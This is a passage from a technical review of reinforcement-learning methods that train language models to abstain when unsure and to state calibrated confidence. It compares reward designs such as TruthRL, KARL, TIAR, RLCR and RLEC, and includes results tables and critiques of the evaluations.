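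Brier-1 greatly improved the calibration of stated confidence, but it didn't always help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Qwen 3 4B's calibration error fell from 0.43 to 0.15, while its AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.78. For the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.82 on BigMath, a set of maths problems, but fell from 0.60 to 0.58 on reading-comprehension questions that came with all their sources. The training can teach a model to recognise its errors, but sometimes it mainly lowers the model's stated confidence to a more realistic level.

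### Changing the signal within each group

Other researchers keep abstention in training but change how the program treats it in each group. KARL, for example, gives an abstention the same reward as an error, −1, if the group contains at least one right answer. If the group contains none, an abstention earns 1.

Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, starts from TruthRL's reward and then changes the advantage of each abstention. They argue that if an answer has probability p of being right, abstaining avoids an expected loss of 1 − p and gives up an expected gain of p, so an abstention should be worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. They estimate p from the share of attempts in the group that were right. TIAR adds 1 − 2p only after calculating the advantages, because adding it to the reward would raise the group's average on hard questions and weaken the signal from right answers. In a test, adding it to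 the reward gave accuracy 0.76 percentage points lower than TruthRL's reward did.

The two methods have opposite effects on the group in the first example. These are the advantages of each abstention after division by the standard deviation:

| Group of eight | TruthRL | KARL | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions | 1.73 | 1.73 | 2.73 |
| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 abstentions | 0.71 | −0.38 | 1.37 |
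| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.71 | −1.29 | −1.37 |

KARL discourages abstention as soon as the model produces a right answer. TIAR encourages abstention even more than TruthRL does, because five of the six attempts were wrong. TIAR's adjustment changes sign at p = 50%, so it strengthens the incentives that TruthRL's reward already creates but doesn't move the threshold.

KARL's reward doesn't discourage abstention in groups without a right answer. Gao and colleagues blame early collapse on this, so they divide training into two stages. In the first, part of the data uses a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a group without a right answer has no effect. The rest uses KARL's reward, so that the model keeps the ability to abstain. In the second stage, all the data uses KARL's reward.

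In the earlier table of results for Llama, KARL scored 3 points more than TruthRL's reward at a penalty of 1. On three other sets of questions, which the model hadn't trained on, it scored between 4 and 13 points more, but on Natural Questions at a penalty of 3 it scored 7 points less. KARL probably produces a model that answers at lower confidence. If a model has a 20% chance of being right on each attempt, a group of eight attempts contains at least one right answer 83% of the time, so KARL will usually discourage it from abstaining. That increases the number of right answers, but at that confidence the model should abstain when the penalty is 1.

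The evidence for TIAR is weaker. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 questions for only 20 steps, and ran the training once. They tested the models on AbstentionBench, where many questions have no proper answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Recognising such questions is a different skill from recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. TIAR did better than TruthRL's reward on only 17 of 31 sets of questions, and its average accuracy was almost the same. Accuracy and the quality of abstentions both fell sharply when they reduced the strength of the adjustment to 0.3, but not at 0 or 1. They suggest that a small adjustment makes training unstable, but a single bad run could also explain the drop.

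Zhang and colleagues propose instead to train the model only to answer correctly and to decide afterwards which answers to withhold. Their preferred version uses a probe of the model's activations to predict whether an answer is right. At the same coverage as the TruthRL models, this method's error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of the advantage came from Qwen3 8B, which reasons before it answers, while TruthRL was slightly ahead for the other two models.

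The overall difference is too small and uneven to show that either method is better at choosing which questions to answer. But anyone using the probe can change the threshold without retraining the model, while Zhang and colleagues couldn't reliably change the TruthRL models' coverage even by retraining them with a different reward. The probe needs several thousand marked answers, though, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on the kinds of questions used to fit it.

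### When training leads to collapse

Tan and colleagues' results for Brier-2 help to show when a model gives up. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on four sets of questions and didn't divide by the standard deviation, so that step can't be the cause. The table gives accuracy before and after this training:

| Questions | Before | Right answers only | Brier-1 | Brier-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 25.0% | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.1% |
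| HotpotQA, all sources | 43.6% | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% |
| HotpotQA, some sources removed | 27.9% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 28.6% |
| DeepMath | 16.3% | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.02% |

The model began below 50% on all four, so at first it would have earned more by giving up on most questions. On BigMath and the full version of HotpotQA, it learned to get about two-thirds of questions right, both when trained on right answers alone and with Brier-2. On DeepMath, where training on right answers alone took it only to 42%, Brier-2 made it give up on almost every question. Starting accuracy alone therefore doesn't decide the outcome. It also seems to matter whether the model can learn to get enough questions right to make trying worthwhile before it learns to give up.

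The collapse on DeepMath also went further than the reward justified. The model trained only on right answers got 53% of the easiest third of the questions right, so attempting them was worth slightly more on average than giving up. Brier-2 still reduced accuracy on those questions to zero, which is the kind of spillover from hard questions to easier ones that Che and colleagues describe. The model was more selective on HotpotQA with some of the sources removed, where Brier-2 reduced accuracy by 16% on the easy questions and 54% on the hard ones, compared with training only on right answers.

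Partial abstention was the more common outcome in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with TruthRL's reward. Coverage was lower on harder questions, ranging from about 20% for the two Qwen models on PopQA to 90% for Llama on TriviaQA.

Details of the training matter too. Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions with the same three rewards, but their models behaved quite differently:

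| Model | Trained by | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Gao and colleagues | 46% | 35% | 12% | 23 |
| Llama | Zhang and colleagues | 77% | 51% | 26% | 25 |
| Qwen | Gao and colleagues | 17% | 12% | 5% | 7 |
| Qwen | Zhang and colleagues | 51% | 30% | 21% | 10 |

Zhang and colleagues had the models reason briefly before answering and left malformed replies out of the results, which may account for some of the gap. The scores differ by only 2 or 3 points, though coverage differs by more than 30 percentage points. In both cases, the extra answers in Zhang and colleagues' runs were right 53–54% of the time, just above the 50% needed to break even at a penalty of 1, so they added little to the score. At a penalty of a quarter point, the same answers are valuable, and Zhang and colleagues' Llama would score 45 points per 100 questions to Gao and colleagues'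 32.

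## Training experiments with penalties that vary

With one fixed penalty, a model can score well by learning which kinds of question to decline. If the penalty varies between prompts, and with it the confidence threshold for answering, the model also has to change its choice on the same question. For example, a model with a 70% chance of knowing when a bridge opened should give the year at a threshold of 50% and decline at 90%, so it can't rely on always answering or always declining questions about bridges.

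A model can abstain more as the threshold t rises and still skip the wrong questions. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on 50 questions and a 40% chance on another 50, and that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention scores 0. At a threshold of 25%, the model should answer all 100 questions, for an expected score of 40. At 75%, it should answer only the first 50, for an expected score of 7.5. If it instead drops 50 questions at random at 75%, it also answers 50, but on average only 65% of its answers are right and it loses 5 points.

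Researchers have tried to train this behaviour in two ways. One is to put the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. The other is to train the model to state a confidence and have a program withhold the answer when that confidence is below the threshold. The two methods are related because the usual reward for the second comes from averaging the same scores over every threshold.

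### From averaged thresholds to the Brier score

Let p be the confidence the model states, and let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program shows the answer whenever p is at least t. A shown answer scores y − t and a withheld one scores 0, so thresholds above p add nothing. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average score is

∫₀ᵖ (y − t) dt = yp − p²/2.

Now take the Brier-1 reward from the previous section, written here as y − (p − y)². Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and so

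y − (p − y)² = y − p² + 2py − y² = 2py − p².

This is exactly twice the average score.

If the model states 80% confidence, the program shows its answer at every threshold up to 80%. A right answer then scores 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48 on average, and a wrong one scores −0.32. The Brier form gives twice these scores: 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 for a right answer and 0 − 0.64 = −0.64 for a wrong one.

Exaggerating confidence lowers the model's average score. If its real chance of being right is 60%, stating 80% earns an average of 0.6 × 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.16, while stating 60% earns 0.18. The 0.02 difference comes from thresholds between 60% and 80%, where the program shows an answer that it should have withheld.

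Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive this reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* and point out that the thresholds needn't be equally likely. As long as their distribution covers the whole range, a model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence. Wu, Liu and colleagues also tried a distribution that gives extra weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a reward much like log loss.

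### Averaged thresholds as an evaluation score

The same averaging can test a model without training it. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, define the Behavioral Alignment Score, which starts from the version of the rule where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). Averaging over thresholds makes this differ from the version with smaller numbers, because a wrong answer at a threshold of 99% loses 99 points in one version and 0.99 in the other. A right answer with confidence p now scores p, and a wrong one scores p + ln(1 − p):

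| Stated confidence | Smaller numbers, right | Smaller numbers, wrong | Behavioral Alignment Score, right | Behavioral Alignment Score, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.38 | −0.13 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.80 | −0.81 |
| 99% | 0.50 | −0.49 | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.9% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −5.91 |

Both averages give a model its best expected score when it reports its confidence honestly, but only the second has a penalty for wrong answers that grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 100%. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses the score for AI agents, notes that one wrong answer given with near certainty can dominate the total. The result therefore depends heavily on how the examiner handles a stated confidence of 100%.

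Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues asked twelve models, including GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to give an answer and a confidence in one reply. All twelve scored above zero on MedQA and below zero on SimpleQA, where scores ranged from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. Averaged over thresholds, someone who relied on the models' stated confidence on SimpleQA would have done better by discarding every answer.

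The score can distinguish models that perform about equally on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had calibration errors of 0.68 and 0.69, and their error rates at matched coverage were about the same on average. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama assigned near-certain confidence to more of its wrong answers.

A small change to the prompt removed most of Llama's losses. When the researchers asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, its score rose to −0.25, with little change in accuracy. Recalibrating the original confidence figures on marked questions greatly improved the score, to 0.02, but Llama would have scored about the same by giving 19%, its overall accuracy, as its confidence in every answer. Recalibration corrected Llama's overconfidence, although the adjusted figures hardly distinguished right answers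 from wrong ones.

### Threshold in the prompt or confidence in the reply

Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on maths problems in both ways. In the version they call explicit risk thresholding, each prompt stated a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1, along with the matching penalty, and the model could reply that it didn't know. They tested the model every ten training steps, up to step 60, on AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition.

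The model learned to abstain, but at much the same rate whatever the threshold. It declined questions even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty, and the ratio of right to wrong answers didn't rise with the threshold. The researchers attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once and dropped the method after these preliminary runs.

In the other version, the model always answered and stated a confidence, and its reward was the average derived above. The researchers compared this stated confidence with the predictions of the critic from ordinary training, a second network that predicts the reward a reply will earn. When only right answers earn a reward, the critic's prediction is an estimate of the chance that the reply is right.

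The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems. They also tried the trained models on SimpleQA, although the training had contained only maths:

| Model | Accuracy, BeyondAIME | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, SimpleQA | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 29% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Trained on right answers only | 36% | 0.79 | 0.56 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
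| Trained to state confidence | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 6% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Critic's prediction | 39% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 3% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, stated confidence | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 44% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

On maths, training clearly made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, since uniformly lowering its confidence would not have raised the AUROC to 0.90. The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair, because GPT-5 had no special training for the task and BeyondAIME resembles the problems the small model was trained on.

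Some of this ability carried over to factual questions, where AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. But the table has no SimpleQA result for the stated confidence of the model trained only on right answers, so ordinary training may account for part of the rise. Calibration transferred badly. The calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.46, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45 but well above Grok-4's 0.31, though the paper's abstract describes it as on a par with both. Since the model was right 6% of the time, an error that large means it still stated far too much confidence.

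The model answered every question and a program withheld some of the answers, so the researchers could grade the withheld answers too. On BeyondAIME, at nearly every threshold t, the proportion of correct answers was above t among those shown and below t among those withheld.

Wu, Liu and colleagues also trained the model to state its confidence in each step of its solution, but graded only the final answer. Multiplying the step confidences to get an overall confidence gave the model a poor incentive. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, so the overall confidence can be suitably low even when the model overrates every step. Using the lowest step confidence as the overall confidence worked better, and raised the AUROC for individual steps from 0.62 to 0.79.

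### Calibration rewards tested on other subjects

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already used the same reward without deriving it from thresholds. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They prove that it encourages both accuracy and honest confidence. The proof also covers other scoring rules whose penalties are bounded, but not log loss.

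They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the relevant source paragraphs so that some questions lacked the necessary evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six sets from elsewhere, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense:

| Confidence from | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other sets | AUROC | Calibration error |
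|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, stated | 40% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only, stated | 63% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 54% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right answers only, token probabilities | 63% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 54% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Right answers only, separate classifier | 63% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 54% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated | 62% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, most of RLCR's gain was in calibration. The token probabilities of the model trained only on right answers ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, and recalibrating them would have fixed their scale. RLCR's main advantage was on the other six datasets, where it ranked answers best. The separate classifier, a second model of the same size trained to predict which answers were right, fell to an AUROC of 0.58 on those datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model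 learns a more general sense of its errors when it produces the answer and the confidence together.

RLCR also made stated confidence more consistent. When the model answered the same question several times, its confidence varied less between replies that reached the same answer, and it gave high confidence to contradictory answers less often. But the model never had the option to abstain, so these results can't show whether it would act on its stated confidence.

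### Why models ignored the threshold in the prompt

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, repeated explicit risk thresholding, and it failed in the same way. At thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90%, the abstention rates were almost the same throughout training. They blame the step that divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can erase the size of a penalty, as explained in the previous section. It can't erase the size completely when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. But such groups were rare and became rarer, until most groups had a single reward value and so no effect on training. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't help.

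Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. That creates a new problem, because the penalty t/(1 − t) is so large at high thresholds that they dominate training. They therefore multiply all the rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, which leaves the break-even threshold unchanged, and raise b steadily from 0 to 1 during training. In a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention has these advantages:

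| Threshold | With division | RLEC at the start (b = 0) | RLEC at the end (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.73 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.73 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 90% | 1.73 | 6.75 | 0.68 |

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 maths and HotpotQA questions. A tenth of the prompts had a threshold of 0, and the rest had one drawn from 0 to 90%. The prompts gave the threshold but not the penalty. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate on eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers restored the division, the abstention rates coincided again, which is strong evidence for their diagnosis.

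An accuracy of 81% is still too low for a threshold of 90%, so the model would have scored better by declining every question.

The model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. At a threshold of 0, where it was supposed to answer everything, it was right on 57% of questions. At a threshold of 90%, it answered about 51 in 100 and got about 41 right. If it would also have got those 41 right at a threshold of 0, then it would have got about a third of the declined questions right (16 of 49). But the benchmarks range from school maths, where it was right 92% of the time, to SimpleQA Verified, where it was right 5% of the time. A model that could only tell school maths from obscure facts would show a similar gap in accuracy between answered and declined questions. There is better evidence from the AIME problems, where raising the threshold removed wrong answers much faster than right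 ones.

He and colleagues also tested thresholds between 90% and 95%, which the training had not included. On AIME, with 1,024 attempts at each problem, abstention kept rising smoothly across this range. The test went only a little beyond the training range and used a familiar kind of question.

For comparison, they trained the same models with RLCR and used a program to withhold answers below the threshold. The last column is the average score over ten thresholds from 0 to 90%, in points per 100 questions:

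| Model | Training | Accuracy when answering everything | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Right answers only | 58.2% | 16.7 |
| 4 billion | RLCR with a program | 57.4% | 23.5 |
| 4 billion | RLEC | 57.4% | 21.4 |
| 30 billion | Right answers only | 64.0% | 19.5 |
| 30 billion | RLCR with a program | 64.2% | 23.6 |
| 30 billion | RLEC | 64.1% | 26.1 |

RLCR did better with the small model and RLEC did better with the large one, but each result comes from a single training run. At equal coverage, the two large models had similar error rates. RLEC's was slightly lower when the researchers pooled all the questions, and RLCR's was slightly lower when they weighted the benchmarks equally. RLEC's higher score with the large model therefore seems to come more from a better threshold for abstaining than from better separation of right and wrong answers.

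The paper also reports how far accuracy fell short of the threshold, averaged over the ten thresholds. For the small models, the shortfall was 1.3 points with RLEC and 9.0 with RLCR, but the second figure is probably an artefact. He and colleagues count accuracy as zero when a model answers nothing, so a model that answered nothing at the 90% threshold but met the other nine would have an average shortfall of 90/10, or exactly 9.0 points. For the large models, the shortfall was 0.1 points with RLEC and 2.5 with RLCR, and this difference looks real.

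Both methods had negative average scores on the hard factual questions in SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, at both model sizes, so declining every question would have scored higher. With the large model, RLCR scored −31 on SimpleQA Verified, the same as training on right answers only. This result is much less encouraging for transfer than what Damani and colleagues found.

### A trained policy against a trained filter

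*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares training a model to abstain with leaving it unchanged and training a separate checker for its answers. The researchers used Qwen3-14B and TriviaQA. They trained the answering model with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in the prompt and tested it at 65% and 85%. They repeated each kind of training three times.

The most useful control is a model trained on prompts with the same varying thresholds but always rewarded as if the threshold were 75%. If varying the reward teaches a model to follow the threshold, this control should follow it less closely.

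The alternative was a filter. The original model answered every question, and a program withheld any answer whose recalibrated P(True) was below the threshold. For the learned selector, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on 8,000 marked answers to make this judgement better. The table averages the two test thresholds, with scores in points per 100 questions:

| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Wrong, as a share of answers | Score, TriviaQA | Score, Natural Questions |
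|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in prompt | 79% | 43% | −14.1 | −27.9 |
| Trained, reward follows threshold | 28% | 22% | 0.9 | −2.3 |
| Trained, reward fixed at 75% | 46% | 31% | −2.7 | −7.7 |
| Filter with recalibrated P(True) | 20% | 23% | 2.4 | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 31% | 15% | 4.2 | −1.2 |
| Abstaining on everything | 0% | None | 0 | 0 |

Training made the model much more cautious but barely taught it to follow the threshold. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by 2.0 percentage points for the model trained with a reward that followed the threshold and by 2.2 points for the control. The difference in score between these two versions was positive in two of the three repeats and negative in the other, so it could be due to chance.

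The reward may be one reason these runs failed to teach the model to distinguish the thresholds. The runs didn't divide by the standard deviation, but they used the version of the reward with smaller numbers throughout, which is RLEC's reward with b fixed at 1. When He and colleagues trained with that setting, their model also failed to distinguish the thresholds. The runs were also short, with 504 training questions each, so the failure may reflect the training more than the limits of what a model of this size can learn.

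The selector did learn to recognise errors. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the original P(True). At a threshold of 65%, both filters happened to show about 40% of answers, but 16% of the answers shown by the selector were wrong, compared with 23% for the original filter. This difference can't come from abstaining more, because both filters judged the same answers and showed almost the same share of them. It can't come from recalibration either, because using the same 8,000 labels only to rescale the original P(True) made no difference.

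On Natural Questions, which neither filter had seen, the selector still ranked answers better (0.79 compared with 0.65) but scored below zero. Strict marking partly explains the negative score. The researchers reviewed 150 replies and found that 40 marked wrong were acceptable. With those corrections, the selector scored −0.4, which is too close to zero to tell whether its true score is positive or negative.

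### Which checks the training studies made

Several results could make a model look as though it recognises its errors when it has only become more cautious. The four studies guarded against different ones:

| Check | Wu, Liu and colleagues | Damani and colleagues | He and colleagues | *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to thresholds not used in training | No: the prompted version failed before this question arose | No: no thresholds | Yes, 90–95%, on AIME only | Yes, 65% and 85%, with very little response from the trained policy |
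| Transfer to new subjects | Yes, maths to trivia | Yes, six other sets | Yes, to science and trivia | To a second set of factual questions only |
| Discrimination at equal coverage | AUROC only | AUROC only | Yes, compared with RLCR | For the filters, not for the trained policy |
| Accuracy on declined questions when forced to answer | Yes, on maths | No: the model declined nothing | Only for all questions together | No |
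| Agreement of the model's own choices with its stated confidence | No | No | No | No |

The empty last row matters most for using abstention as a measure of confidence. In the stated-confidence methods, a program decides whether to abstain based on the model's stated confidence, so the agreement between the two is automatic and isn't evidence about the model. The RLEC model makes its own decisions, but the researchers never asked it to state its confidence as a number. They compared the overall spread of confidence implied by its abstentions with the confidence stated by the RLCR model, but these are different models, and the comparison doesn't match individual questions.

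The other large gap, for models that decide for themselves whether to answer, is the lack of results from forced answers. He and colleagues already have the necessary data, since they ran every question at a threshold of 0. They could use these answers to measure marginal accuracy, for example on the questions that the model answered at a threshold of 60% but declined at 70%. Doing this separately for each benchmark would show whether the model can judge its chances on individual questions or only on whole subjects.

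The missing comparison with stated confidence would also be easy to make. An examiner could ask RLEC's model, in a separate conversation, how likely each answer is to be right, and check whether that probability is close to the threshold at which the model starts to decline the question. With RLCR's model, the examiner could remove the program, state a penalty of 9 in the prompt, and check whether the model withholds the answers to which it gives less than a 90% chance of being right.
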